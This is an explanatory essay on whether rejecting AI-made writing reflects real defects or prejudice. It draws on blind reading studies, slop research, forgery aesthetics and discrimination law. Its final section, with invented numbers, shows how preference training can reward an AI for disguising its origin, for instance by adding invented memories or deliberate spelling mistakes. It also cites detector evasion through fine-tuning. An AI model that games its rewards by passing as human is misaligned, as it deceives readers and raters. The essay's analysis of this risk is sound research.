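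A detector can also miss people who work harder to hide their use of AI. Dibia cites research in which leading detectors flagged 97 per cent of literary prose that a model wrote on direct request, but only 3 per cent after researchers had trained the model further on a particular author's books. *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (Entangled Text, 2026) reports that Coral Hart, who says she has written 370 novels with AI since 2025, advises other authors not to disclose that they use it. Her advice will appeal to writers who see others lose contracts over a suspicion, and if more of them follow it, readers will have more reason to suspect other writers too.

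## What real defects do audiences notice that quality checks miss?

Readers may be right that a book is bad even if they are wrong that a machine wrote it. Blind tests help show when a complaint is about the text itself.

### Trained and general readers

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked language models and 28 human writers to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie, from the same detailed descriptions of content. Nearly all the writers were students or graduates of leading American master's programmes in creative writing. They also judged the passages, though never their own, alongside 516 college-educated general readers. Each judge saw a human passage beside an AI one and chose the better written.

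In one condition, the AI passages came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same instructions and sample excerpts as the human writers. In the other, they came from versions of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on a single author's complete works.

The paper reports the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a passage that wins 75 per cent of the time has odds of 3. The ratio here divides the AI passage's odds of winning by the human passage's. Since one of the two always wins, and p is the AI's share of the wins,

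odds ratio = [p ÷ (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) ÷ p]

A ratio of 1 is a tie, and anything lower favours the human. These ratios make the gap look larger than the win shares do. If the AI wins 75 per cent of the time, the ratio is 3 divided by one third, or 9, although the AI wins only three times as often as the human. The table gives both the ratio and the share for writing quality.

| Odds ratio (AI's share of the choices) | Trained readers | General readers |
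|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Fine-tuned AI | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |

When the AI was only prompted, trained readers chose the human passage almost three times as often as the AI's, while general readers slightly preferred the AI's. After the AI was fine-tuned, both groups preferred its passages. A publisher that tested the prompted passages only on general readers would have found them technically adequate and missed what the trained readers disliked.

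In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) analysed the reasons judges gave for their choices. General readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow, while trained readers wrote about narrative voice, the characters' inner lives and the effect of particular images or sentences. Trained readers also agreed with each other more. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on the quality of prompted passages was 0.41, compared with 0.08 among general readers. The general readers' preference for the AI was therefore a slight average tendency among people with very different tastes.

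Agreement among trained readers suggests that they noticed something in the text, but they may also have learned in the same few programmes to dislike the same things. In interviews with 21 of the writers, many who found out that they had preferred an AI passage said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

Clichés explain part of the trained readers' dislike. The more confidently the detector Pangram classed a prompted passage as AI, the less likely trained readers were to choose it. Cliché density accounted for 16.4 per cent of that link, and three features of style together accounted for 25.4 per cent. After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for an estimated 1.3 per cent, and the true figure could be zero.

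About three-quarters of the link before fine-tuning is still unexplained. Some of it may reflect faults that the researchers didn't measure, and some may reflect prejudice against AI writing. Judges who aren't told the source can still guess it, and people who know AI prose well often guess correctly. The trained readers' change in preference after fine-tuning doesn't show which explanation is right, because fine-tuning made the passages both less clichéd and much harder to recognise as AI.

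### Newer models and longer passages

The models in that experiment date from 2024, and newer tests give mixed results. In March 2026, *The New York Times* published a quiz that paired short human and AI passages. More than 86,000 readers took it, and 54 per cent preferred the AI's writing, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. However, the AI had picked the human passages before writing its own versions, and *AI or Humans?* (2026), a blog post about the quiz, complained that some of those passages weren't especially good. FlowingData (2026), a website about data and charts, pointed out that short, isolated passages don't require sustained coherence, and expected human writers to do better in longer ones.

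*Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026) reports a blind test of scripts for short dramas, but the test is too small to settle much. A professional screenwriter preferred the AI's script to the human original in 9 of 15 pairs, which could easily happen by chance. Two of the five readers were also authors of the paper.

In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) tested literary translation with much longer texts. They gave 15 keen readers the openings of recent French, Polish and Japanese novels in English. Each opening ran to about 8,000 words and came in two versions, one by the published translator and one by a system built on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Two people read both versions of each opening straight through, then compared them at least a day later in pieces of about 300 words.

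After reading straight through, readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons, which could be chance. When they compared the texts piece by piece, they preferred it in 522 of 772 cases (68 per cent), which was statistically significant. They also highlighted good and poor wording, and marked as poor about 101 of every thousand words in the AI's text and 43 in the human's. In Wiesław Myśliwski's *Needle's Eye*, for example, the AI wrote that a man's "legs refuse obedience and his eyes no longer come together in seeing". The human translator wrote "your eyes can't make out the world".

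Suspicion of AI authorship probably doesn't explain most of this. Readers correctly identified the AI version in only 17 of 30 cases, or 57 per cent. In 28 of the 30, they believed their preferred version was the human one, much as people who loved an AI picture tended to credit it to a human. If those beliefs had produced the preferences, the human version would have won only about 57 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough because there were so few readers, but they also marked specific phrases that anyone can check.

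The faults were unevenly spread. In 42 per cent of the AI's pieces, at least a tenth of the words were marked "poor", compared with 12 per cent of the human's pieces. A short sample could easily come from one of the AI's good stretches. The AI also did better on some books than others, and readers preferred its version of one novel 88 per cent of the time.

The automatic quality checks missed all this. Ferstler and colleagues tried three, and each rated the AI's translations above the human ones. One check, in which a language model answers questions about a translation, scored the AI at 0.996 and the human translators at 0.920. The AI's high score is unsurprising, because the translation system had used a modified version of that check to decide which passages needed revising. But the other two checks, which the system had not used this way, also favoured the AI.

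Faults in a story's plot are even harder to see in a short passage. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,272 human short stories from anthologies with about 51,000 that five recent models wrote from the same premises. One of those models, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 304 questions about each story. According to its answers, the narrator explained the theme in 77 per cent of the AI stories and 52 per cent of the human ones, and 79 per cent of the AI stories had no subplot, compared with 57 per cent of the human ones. The AI stories were also about twice as likely to convey emotion through the body, for example by describing a frightened character's tightening chest.

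These habits remained after the researchers edited clichés and overwritten prose out of 278 of the stories. A program that used only storytelling choices could still distinguish AI stories from human ones almost as well as before.

Some of these differences may not be defects. No readers rated the stories, and a short story can be better without a subplot. The human stories had also passed an editor's selection, which the AI stories never faced. But many readers would recognise a narrator who explains the moral as a fault, and a check of individual sentences would miss it.

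### What people mean by slop

Readers often call such writing "slop", a word for text or media that they find generic, padded or empty and associate with AI. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025), researchers asked 19 specialists in fields such as journalism, linguistics and philosophy to define it. They sorted the answers into seven faults under three themes:

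| Theme | Fault | What is wrong with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the information | Density | It uses many words to say little |
| | Relevance | It wanders from the task or subject |
| Quality of the information | Factuality | It contains false or invented claims |
| | Bias | It is one-sided, or lacks a point of view it needs |
| Style | Structure | It repeats itself or follows a template |
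| | Coherence | Its sentences or ideas are badly organised |
| | Tone | It is wordy, stilted or wrong for the occasion |

Three professional copy-editors read news articles, some written by humans and some by AI, and short answers to search queries. For each text, the editors said whether it was slop overall and then marked the faulty passages. All three marked one passage, about how Roman physicians treated injured gladiators, as irrelevant. A spelling or grammar check would not have flagged it.

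Editors were more likely to call a text slop overall when they had marked more passages in it, and all seven faults helped predict that verdict. Overall, relevance was the best predictor, narrowly ahead of density and tone, but the best predictors varied with the text's purpose. For the short answers, they were false claims and poor structure, while in news articles the editors objected more to padding, digressions and an unsuitable tone. These are only associations, and an editor who had already called an article slop may have looked harder for faults in it.

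The editors agreed much more about which passages to mark than about whether a text was slop overall. Depending on the pair, 64 to 80 per cent of the passages one editor marked overlapped with the other's. Their agreement on the overall judgment was close to chance, and it was still low on a measure that accounts for most texts not being slop. So two editors may object to the same paragraph but disagree about whether the whole article is slop.

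AI judges did poorly at the same task. The editors labelled about a third of the texts slop, but GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini, given the same written guide, labelled between 3 and 8 per cent that way, and their labels hardly matched the editors'. Newer models may do better, but a developer who used one of these three to screen out slop would have let most of it through.

### Ten good stories with one plot

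Some faults are visible only when works are compared with one another. Suppose a magazine sends each of ten stories to a different judge, and every story passes with a score of 6 out of 7. The editor then reads all ten and finds that in every one, a widow discovers her husband's letters in a lighthouse and forgives him. Ten stories with different plots could have earned the same scores, so the editor couldn't have detected the repetition from the scores alone.

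Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found this pattern in an early experiment that let some short-story writers get ideas from a language model. Readers found these stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, but the stories were also more alike than those people wrote without help, so readers had a narrower range to choose from.

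Models that write whole stories also repeat themselves. In one example from *Echoes in AI* (2025), a bakery appeared as a landmark in 16 of 100 outputs. According to the research summary in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), human writers' plots rarely recur in this way.

Different models can also produce similar work. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each give 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time". They used a program to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how closely the lists matched. Very similar answers score near 1, and answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average score above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different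 models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two versions of the model Qwen gave identical answers, beginning "Empower Your Journey".

These similarity scores overstate the problem. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, note that answers to the same request resemble each other simply because they share a subject and a format. Even when two answers expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, they typically scored about 0.7, and 20 to 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original paper scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real.

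Nobody knows how much of this similarity is specific to machines, because neither team has a sample of human answers for comparison. About 80 per cent of the answers that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from newer models used the metaphor of time as a river, but people have used it since antiquity. Schaeffer's team tried to collect human answers through an online service, but suspected that AI had written most of what they received.

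Users can reduce the sameness a little. In the same study, telling a model to write as a poet who avoids clichés cut the share of answers using the most common idea from 48 to about 35 per cent (excluding answers too vague to classify), but the number of distinct ideas hardly rose.

*StoryScope* does compare AI stories with human ones, which came from anthologies. The researchers measured how unusual each story's combination of plot, structure and other narrative choices was. About 25 per cent of the human stories were among the rarest tenth overall, compared with 7 per cent of the AI stories. Of the six stories written from each premise, the human one was the most unusual 58 per cent of the time, compared with the 17 per cent expected by chance. The anthologies' editors may again account for part of this gap, since they presumably turned down many ordinary stories.

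Readers who see a lot of AI writing probably mind the sameness most, but none of these studies tested whether people like a story less after reading similar ones. An easy test would be to give people ten similar stories in a row and see whether their ratings fall.

### Documents that leave the thinking to the reader

An office document can look finished when the hard part is still to do. Suppose a manager asks which of two suppliers to use and gets four tidy pages on the strengths of each, with no recommendation. The pages are accurate and well written, but after ten minutes of reading, the manager still has to make the decision.

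Researchers at Stanford University and BetterUp, a workplace coaching company, use the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that "appears polished but lacks real substance" (quoted in Axios, *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*, 2025). In their survey, 40 per cent of American desk workers said they had received some in the previous month. More than half said it annoyed them, and about half rated the colleague who sent it as less creative, capable or reliable (Fortune, 2025).

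The survey is weak evidence of how common or costly the problem is because it relies on self-reports. BetterUp questioned 1,150 full-time desk workers online in August and September 2025. The respondents estimated that 15.4 per cent of the work they received was workslop, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*. They also estimated that they spent 1 hour 51 minutes dealing with each case. People remember irritating episodes well and may exaggerate them. They also can't always know whether a colleague used AI, and some may blame it for any empty memo, as some Amazon reviewers did with bad books.

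The cost figures should be read with caution too. BetterUp reports a loss of $186 a month per employee and over $9 million a year for a company of 10,000, but $186 a month for all 10,000 would be more than $22 million a year. The two figures roughly match only if the $186 applies to the 40 per cent who received workslop. BetterUp also has a commercial interest, because it presents its own product as the solution.

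The basic complaint is still plausible, and it closely resembles the copy-editors' complaints about density and relevance. The four pages on suppliers would pass a check for spelling, layout and completeness. The fault appears only when someone tries to use them, so the recipient can notice it more easily than the sender.

### Faces and voices that don't match

People can also react to a flaw they can't name. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people warm to robots as the robots become more humanlike, until a robot is almost human and suddenly seems eerie. He called this drop in warmth the uncanny valley.

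People seem to dislike mismatches, such as very realistic skin around eyes that are too large. The evidence for this is better than for the idea that anything nearly human is unsettling, which has had mixed support in later experiments. In a 2011 experiment, Mitchell and colleagues showed people videos of a robot and a man, each with either a human or a synthetic voice. Viewers found the robot with the human voice and the man with the synthetic voice eerier than the matched pairs. A character could therefore pass separate tests of its face and voice and still make people uneasy.

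## How can a real defect be told apart from a prejudice?

A clichéd plot or a mismatched voice is a reason to reject a work no matter who made it. But people often reject machine work without saying why, and an observer can't infer their reason from their choices alone.

### One refusal, several explanations

Suppose a reader chooses a human's poem over an AI's, but would have preferred the AI's if she had not known who wrote them. She may have chosen well because she values human authorship, or badly because she cares only about the words and wrongly assumes that machines write worse poems.

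Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that watching her for longer wouldn't settle the question. They were studying programs that try to work out what people want from what they do. In their model, a person has a set of values, R, and a way of turning values into choices, p, which includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting choices, π:

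p(R) = π

For any choices and any values, some p connects the two. The proof takes one line: let p be a habit of making exactly those choices, whatever the values are. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data can't help. All four of these readers would refuse the AI's poem:

| What the reader values | How she chooses | What would serve her |
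|---|---|---|
| The words and a human author | She picks what suits her values | The human's poem |
| Only the words | She wrongly assumes that AI poems are worse | The AI's poem |
| Nothing about poems | She refuses AI work out of habit | Either poem |
| AI authorship above all | She always picks what she wants least | The AI's poem |

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the last two readers, absurd as they are. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could describe each explanation, and by that measure absurd explanations are among the simplest. Someone who wants the opposite of what we suppose, and always picks what she wants least, behaves exactly like an ordinary person, and describing her takes little more than two extra minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though they don't prove, that a sensible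 account of a person's values and biases would be much longer, because it would have to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates.

Yet people judge one another's motives every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what is roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and compare the problem to Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from facts about what is. Asking the reader for her reasons also requires such an assumption. Her answer is more behaviour, and an observer who believes it assumes that people usually know what they value, which is fair but doesn't come from the data.

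### What is wrong with a perfect forgery?

Philosophers have argued about the same choice of assumptions for decades, mostly using forged paintings as the example. In the 1930s the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren forged a Vermeer to humiliate the critics who had ignored him. When a Rotterdam museum unveiled the picture in 1937, a leading authority called it "the masterpiece of Johannes Vermeer of Delft". Van Meegeren found forgery profitable and made more. He confessed only after the war, when he was on trial for selling a national treasure to the enemy, and some critics refused to believe him. His confession didn't change the paint on the canvas, so it isn't obvious why anyone should admire the picture less.

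In 1965 the philosopher Alfred Lessing argued that being a forgery makes no difference to a picture's aesthetic value, which depends on what a viewer can see. On this view, learning that a picture is forged should not change anyone's aesthetic judgment of it. The case for this is easy to see. If an authority praised a forged Vermeer for the picture itself, he had no reason to withdraw the praise when he learned of the forgery, and if he praised it for Vermeer's name, he wasn't judging the picture. Lessing did think a forgery fails in another way, because a twentieth-century Vermeer adds nothing new to the history of art. Irvin (2007), in *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding*, objects that this failing doesn't distinguish forgeries from other pictures. If Georges Braque had passed off his Cubist paintings as the work of his colleague Picasso, they would have been forgeries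 in an entirely new style.

Denis Dutton, in *Artistic Crimes* (1979), rejects that dilemma. He imagines a listener who is dazzled by a recording of Liszt's piano studies until he learns that the pianist played at practice speed and engineers sped up the tape. The listener's enthusiasm disappears, and Dutton thinks it should, because the listener was admiring what he thought ten fingers had done. Dutton argues that every work of art is partly a performance, in which somebody solves problems within certain limits, and that a forgery misrepresents what its maker achieved. The philosopher Kendall Walton added, in a comment on a draft, that a Grand Canyon made by an all-powerful God would be like the sped-up recording, "too easy to be impressive". Many people would say the same of a sonnet that a chatbot produced in two seconds.

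Dutton's argument supports a blanket rejection of AI art less than it seems to. He accepts that standards of achievement change, and that listeners may one day admire the engineer's work for what it is. He also thinks it is philistine to treat a forgery as worthless once its origin is known. His complaint is about misrepresentation, which an honest label removes. In *Tool, Collaborator, or Participant*, Cross discusses Jason Allen, who won a digital art prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair with a picture he made using the image generator Midjourney. Many people accused Allen of deception, but he had signed the picture "via Midjourney". The judges hadn't known he used AI, but said they would have given him the prize anyway. Cross thinks critics should ask what Allen did achieve, which may be less than painting the scene by hand but is still an achievement.

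Achievement also matters only up to a point. Irvin imagines a painter with failing eyesight who works through a small magnifying glass and leaves two parts of the canvas mismatched in style. Knowing about her eyesight makes us blame her less, but the mismatch is still a flaw in the painting.

Others who think origins matter stress communication. In *There's no such thing as AI art*, Matravers allows that the maker may not matter when we look at a painting only for its beauty, but argues that art also connects us to another mind. In *Synthetic Disenchantment* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Julia Minarik, a doctoral student in philosophy, imagines two canvases that look identical, one by a human and one by an image generator. She argues that people who value the human's more are "anthropocentric but not misguided", because creative work is part of a project in which people find things worth valuing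 and show them to each other, and a machine that feels nothing can't take part.

Minarik also argues that we appreciate creative choices by imagining how we would have made them, which is harder with an image generator. That argument seems weaker, since most listeners value Bach's fugues without being able to imagine how he wrote them. She limits her claim to creative work and to current AI, and says that a medical breakthrough by a machine is valuable as a medical breakthrough.

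Nelson Goodman's *Languages of Art* (1968), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005) treats as a turning point in the field, considers someone who can't see any difference between an original and its copy but knows from laboratory tests which is which. Goodman held that this knowledge already makes an aesthetic difference, because it gives her a reason to look for distinctions that she may learn to see later. He didn't claim that the copy must be worse.

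Van Meegeren's forgeries support this argument. Each fake that experts accepted made the next look more plausible, even though the later ones contained more of his own mannerisms. Once people knew the pictures were forged, they noticed limp hands and light with no consistent source, and Dutton now finds it hard to see how the later ones fooled anyone. Irvin adds that an undetected forgery distorts how people see genuine works. By the same reasoning, a reader who mistakes a machine's pastiche for a traditional folk tale may misunderstand the real tales she reads next.

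Knowing the source can also make people find faults that aren't there. The AI judges that Haverals and Martin tested treated the typical features of a genre as a merit when a text was labeled human and as formulaic when it was labeled AI. A fault that only people who have read the label can see probably isn't in the work. By contrast, viewers can confirm that the hands in a picture are limp without knowing who painted it.

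### What a blind test leaves open

The words of a poem can't explain a label penalty, because they stay the same when the label changes. Lessing's side and Dutton's side can both accept every number in the experiment and still disagree about the penalty. Lessing's side would call it a mistake, at least as a judgement of the poem, while Dutton's side would say that some of the readers have learned something relevant about the poem.

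Hiding the source from the reader who refused the AI's poem wouldn't show whether she was prejudiced either. If she values only the words, she would probably enjoy the poem because no label misled her. If she values human authorship, she would probably still enjoy it because she would assume a person wrote it.

Researchers sometimes choose a verb that presupposes prejudice. *Creating a digital poet* (2026) reports a blind test in which readers trained in the humanities couldn't reliably identify a machine's poems. The paper soundly concludes that the text itself carries part of a poem's value. But the test doesn't show that the author's identity "biases the judgment", as the paper also claims, because "biases" implies that the identity ought to make no difference. The paper itself says that authorship may affect a poem's meaning, and if so, a reader who takes it into account needn't be biased.

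The label effect is clearly a mistake when the question concerns only the words, such as whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises. Yet in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), people's scores for the reasoning in a text depended mainly on their opinion of AI's ability to reason. One rater wrote, "Oops, the first one was written by AI, but I prefer the first one." A rater who finds an argument hard to follow might sensibly use the source as a clue to its quality, but one who can check the steps doesn't need to. The source does matter to a statement like "I was touched that you wrote to me", which is about the sender and can become false without any change to the letter.

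### When a preference about the source is wrong

Someone who sincerely cares about the source may still be wrong to act on it. In *Chaney v. Plainfield Healthcare Center* (2010), a nursing home resident didn't want help from black nursing assistants. The home complied, and one of the assistants sued. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the home had created a racially charged environment, according to *Accommodating Nursing Home Patients’ Racial “Preferences” Violates Title VII*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner. Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans discrimination at work.

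Such cases still occur. In a lawsuit announced in February, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2026) alleges that a home care company in Michigan sent a black assistant to one town five times in two months, but sent three white colleagues there more than 135 times. The company allegedly told her that residents there "did not care for black people". "Customer preference is not a defense to race discrimination," said one of the commission's lawyers. The EEOC reports that another company settled a similar case by agreeing to pay its home health aides $400,000 and to stop assigning them based on clients' preferences about race or national origin.

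The law allows some preferences about who provides a service. The court in *Chaney* said that a care home may respect a patient's wish for a carer of the same sex, because doing so protects the patient's privacy. A preference about the source should therefore be judged by the interest it serves and any harm it does to other people, rather than condemned just because it concerns the source.

Preferences can also defeat a person's own aims. In *Robophobia*, the legal scholar Andrew Keane Woods argues that people routinely choose humans over machines that perform better, and cites studies in which patients preferred a human even when told that the human was less effective. He is concerned with the harm this bias does to people, whether or not it is unfair to robots. Some of that harm falls on underserved patients. Woods describes a study in which algorithms found disease on these patients' X-rays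 that doctors had missed because of implicit bias, so a hospital that insists on human judgement may preserve that bias.

Rejecting a machine can harm bystanders too. In a shorter article for Lawfare, Woods compares hostility to robots with refusing a vaccine, which puts other people's children at risk. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian, Arizona's governor shut down the company's programme, but he announced no change of policy over the 1,010 people who died in crashes with human drivers in the state that year. A comparison per mile would be fairer, since people drove vastly further than Uber's test cars did. But Woods is right that a machine should be compared with the alternative instead of with perfection.

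He doesn't claim that accuracy is all that matters. Some patients may prefer human doctors because they find them warmer, and he accepts that prioritizing human doctors might benefit patients who feel those doctors treat them with respect.

### Does the comparison hold for a machine?

The comparison with racial discrimination fails because the assistant in Michigan stood to lose her shifts and her job, while a poetry program loses nothing when a reader prefers Emily Dickinson. Prospect's *Is it okay to say clanker?* (2025) points out that insulting AI won't offend it. That could change. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that an AI would deserve moral consideration similar to a person's if it had human-like reasoning and a human-like capacity for joy and suffering. Nobody has shown that the models in the experiments on rejection meet that condition.

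The two preferences also differ in how much people can learn from the source. People can't tell from an assistant's race how well she will help someone wash, but they may learn a good deal about the sender of a sympathy letter from the fact that a machine wrote it.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that contempt for machines harms people indirectly. Salon's *Is “clanker” a slur?* (2025) reports on social media users who liken the word, a slang insult for robots, to racial epithets, and on accusations that some of the jokes are thinly veiled racism. It would take research, not complaints about the jokes, to establish whether joking about robots makes anyone treat people worse. There is better evidence of harm to writers whom readers wrongly accuse of using AI. A rule against all AI assistance would also hurt people who rely on software because they are ill or writing in a second language.

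As far as we know, a person who rejects machine work does the machine no injustice, but they may still be unfair to other people or undermine their own goals.

### Five tests

Five questions can help sort complaints about machine work. They are this reference's synthesis of the evidence and arguments above, and nobody has validated them as a set.

One test is to show the work to readers who don't know its source. If they make the same complaint, the cause is in the work. If they don't, the complaint was probably about the source. But these readers can still guess who wrote a text, they may lack the skill to notice a fault, and a short extract may not contain it.

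One test is whether the alleged defect appears across many works. Checking a complaint about repetition, for example, requires a batch of machine-made works and a batch by people for comparison, since people repeat themselves too. A larger sample also shows whether one bad experience was typical.

One test is whether readers still object once they know how the output was made. Readers seem to distrust headlines labelled as AI-generated partly because they assume that nobody checked them. If a reader stops objecting on learning that an editor did, her objection rested on a false belief; otherwise, she has some other reason.

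One test of an objection is whether it predicts an outcome the person cares about. Employers' scepticism on Freelancer.com passes this test, since they gave less weight to well-tailored proposals at a time when tailoring no longer predicted good work. The right measure depends on what the person wants, so accuracy, which suits someone who wants a reliable forecast, is a poor measure for someone who wants company.

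*Does the person still object after reflection?* Somebody should tell her how the complaint did on the other tests and ask whether she still wants to refuse. A single immediate answer is weak evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed people's judgements of their own values, and a study by Slovic and Tversky in which some participants changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument.

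Armstrong and Mindermann's proof still applies to these tests, because the tests depend on the assumptions that people don't want to act on false beliefs and that a considered view is a better guide to someone's values than a snap reaction. Most people would accept both assumptions, but someone who rejected them could explain every test result differently.

The tests also can't show that a preference is just. The nursing home resident might have stood by that refusal no matter how long they thought about it. The tests help establish whether a preference is informed and really the person's own. Whether anyone else should satisfy it depends on how much doing so would burden them.

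### Four cases

Nobody has run all five tests on any of the cases below, so these are only the likeliest answers.

| Test | Clichéd story | Feed of similar stories | Machine-written condolence letter | Refused correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survives blinding? | Yes, with skilled readers | Yes, if they see the whole batch | No | No |
| Appears across many items? | Often, but one story is enough | Yes | One letter is enough | No, if the program errs less often than the doctor |
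| Survives accurate information? | Yes | Yes | Depends on what the sender did | Depends on the patient's reason |
| Predicts an outcome? | Yes, whether such readers enjoy it | Probably, whether they keep reading | Probably, whether the sender cares | No, if the outcome is recovery |
| Survives reflection? | Probably | Probably | Probably | Not if she mainly wants to recover |

If a reader complains that every frightened character in an AI's story has a tightening chest, an editor could check the complaint by putting the same phrases in a story with a human byline. If readers accept them there, part of the complaint was about the source, but if they object again, the phrases are the problem. The answer may also depend on the audience, because in blind tests general readers slightly preferred AI passages that trained readers disliked. A cliché that spoils a story for a literary magazine may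 do no harm in a bedtime story.

To test the feed, the editor has to hide the sources and show readers the whole batch, then do the same with ten stories by people that share one plot. If readers get just as tired of those, the repetition is a real fault but not one specific to machines, and rewriting the sentences wouldn't fix it.

The condolence letter is different because the recipient can be right to object even if the letter is perfect. A woman whose father has died might be moved by a colleague's letter until she learns that he used a chatbot. If he typed one line and sent the result, her disappointment is justified, because she had taken the letter as a sign that he had thought about her father, and it wasn't one. But if he spent an evening telling the chatbot everything he remembered about her father, and it only put his memories in order, she may well forgive him, because most of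 what she valued in the letter was true.

The patient who refused the program's diagnosis comes closest to having made a plain mistake, but the diagnosis being correct doesn't prove that she made one. She couldn't have known it was correct at the time, and an unreliable program is sometimes right by luck. Whether she made a mistake depends on what she knew about the program and the doctor. Suppose she knew that, among patients like her, the program is right in 95 cases out of 100 and the doctor in 88. If 100 such patients all follow the doctor, seven more of them will act on a wrong diagnosis than if they all follow the program.

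Those figures should reassure her if she thinks her case is unusual, unless she can name a fact that the program lacks. She may instead want someone to take responsibility for the diagnosis. The hospital can then offer her a doctor who goes through the program's finding with her and takes responsibility for the treatment, with no loss of accuracy. If she accepts, she was probably never objecting to the program's judgement. If she still refuses but insists that she cares only about getting well, she is choosing badly by her own standard, although the choice is still hers.

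## What would a model learn from being trained on this rejection?

A hospital can ask a patient why she rejected a program's diagnosis, but preference training data often omit the judge's reasons. A model can therefore learn from a judge's dislike of machines as easily as from a dislike of clichés.

### From a choice to a score

Most preference training relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every output a score, u, and makes the chance that output A beats output B depend only on the difference between their scores:

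chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(uA − uB)))

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function, and e is about 2.718. If the scores are equal, each output has a 50 per cent chance. If A leads by one point, its chance is 73 per cent, and if it leads by two, 88 per cent. Developers often fit a reward model, a program that predicts the scores from the text, and then train the language model to write text that the reward model scores highly.

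Suppose that a judge's score has two parts:

u = q − b × s

Here q is the quality the judge finds in the text, s is how strongly the judge believes that a machine wrote it (from 0 to 1), and b is the penalty for machine origin. Take two AI texts, with invented numbers and a penalty of 0.5. The better text has a quality of 1.0 but sounds like a chatbot, so s is 0.9 and the score is 1.0 − 0.45 = 0.55. The other has a quality of 0.8 but passes more easily for human work, so s is 0.3 and the score is 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65. The worse text wins about 52.5 per cent of the time, but would win about 45 per cent if the judge had no objection to machines.

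The penalty cancels out if the judge knows that a model wrote both texts. Then s is 1 for each, both lose 0.5, and the better text is again ahead by 0.2. Its lead would be the same for any value of b. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that methods of this kind respond only to differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing.

The next table, also invented, shows what three changes to an AI text would gain with b at 0.5.

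| Change to the text | Effect on q | Effect on s | Gain if the source is in doubt | Gain if both texts are known to be AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut a cliché | +0.10 | −0.20 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| Add an invented childhood memory | 0 | −0.30 | +0.15 | 0 |
| Put in two spelling mistakes | −0.05 | −0.20 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

When judges are unsure of the source, all three changes increase the reward, although only cutting the cliché improves the text. Clichés affect both q and s. Half the reward for removing this one comes from better prose and half from better disguise, and a developer who sees only the judges' choices can't separate the two.

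Cancelling also hides real faults that both drafts share. If both open with the same stock phrase, choosing between them can't count against it. Li and colleagues found an extreme case when they trained a version of Llama 2 to rank possible driving decisions. The model put the best decision first on 99.5 per cent of unseen lists, but almost everything it wrote had collapsed into one meaningless string, repeated over and over. Training had shifted the model's internal state in the same direction for good and bad answers, and this shift barely affected the result of the ranking formula. The same kind of collapse occurred in 14 of the 17 models they tried with this training method, though a more standard method didn't cause it.

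### When people know they are talking to a machine

People who rate chatbot answers usually know that a model wrote all of them, so a penalty for machine origin should mostly cancel out if it is the same for every answer, but it may not be. Rubin and colleagues found that an AI label did the most harm to replies that expressed shared feeling. Suppose the penalty b is 0.8 for a reply that says "I know how you feel" and 0.5 for one that gives practical advice. The difference of 0.3 remains even though the rater knows that both are AI-made. Training on it would make the model sound less human, whereas training on ratings given when the source is in doubt would make it sound more human.

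Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) found in *HumT DumT* that the preferred replies sounded less human on average in all five large preference collections they studied, four made up of people's choices and one of GPT-4's. They scored how human each reply sounded by using an older language model, GPT-2, to compare how probable the reply's opening words were after "he said" or "she said" and after "it said". The differences were small. The largest, about 4 per cent, came from a collection with 1,500 participants in 75 countries. Among greetings in that collection, the preferred replies sounded slightly more human, but that difference could be due to chance.

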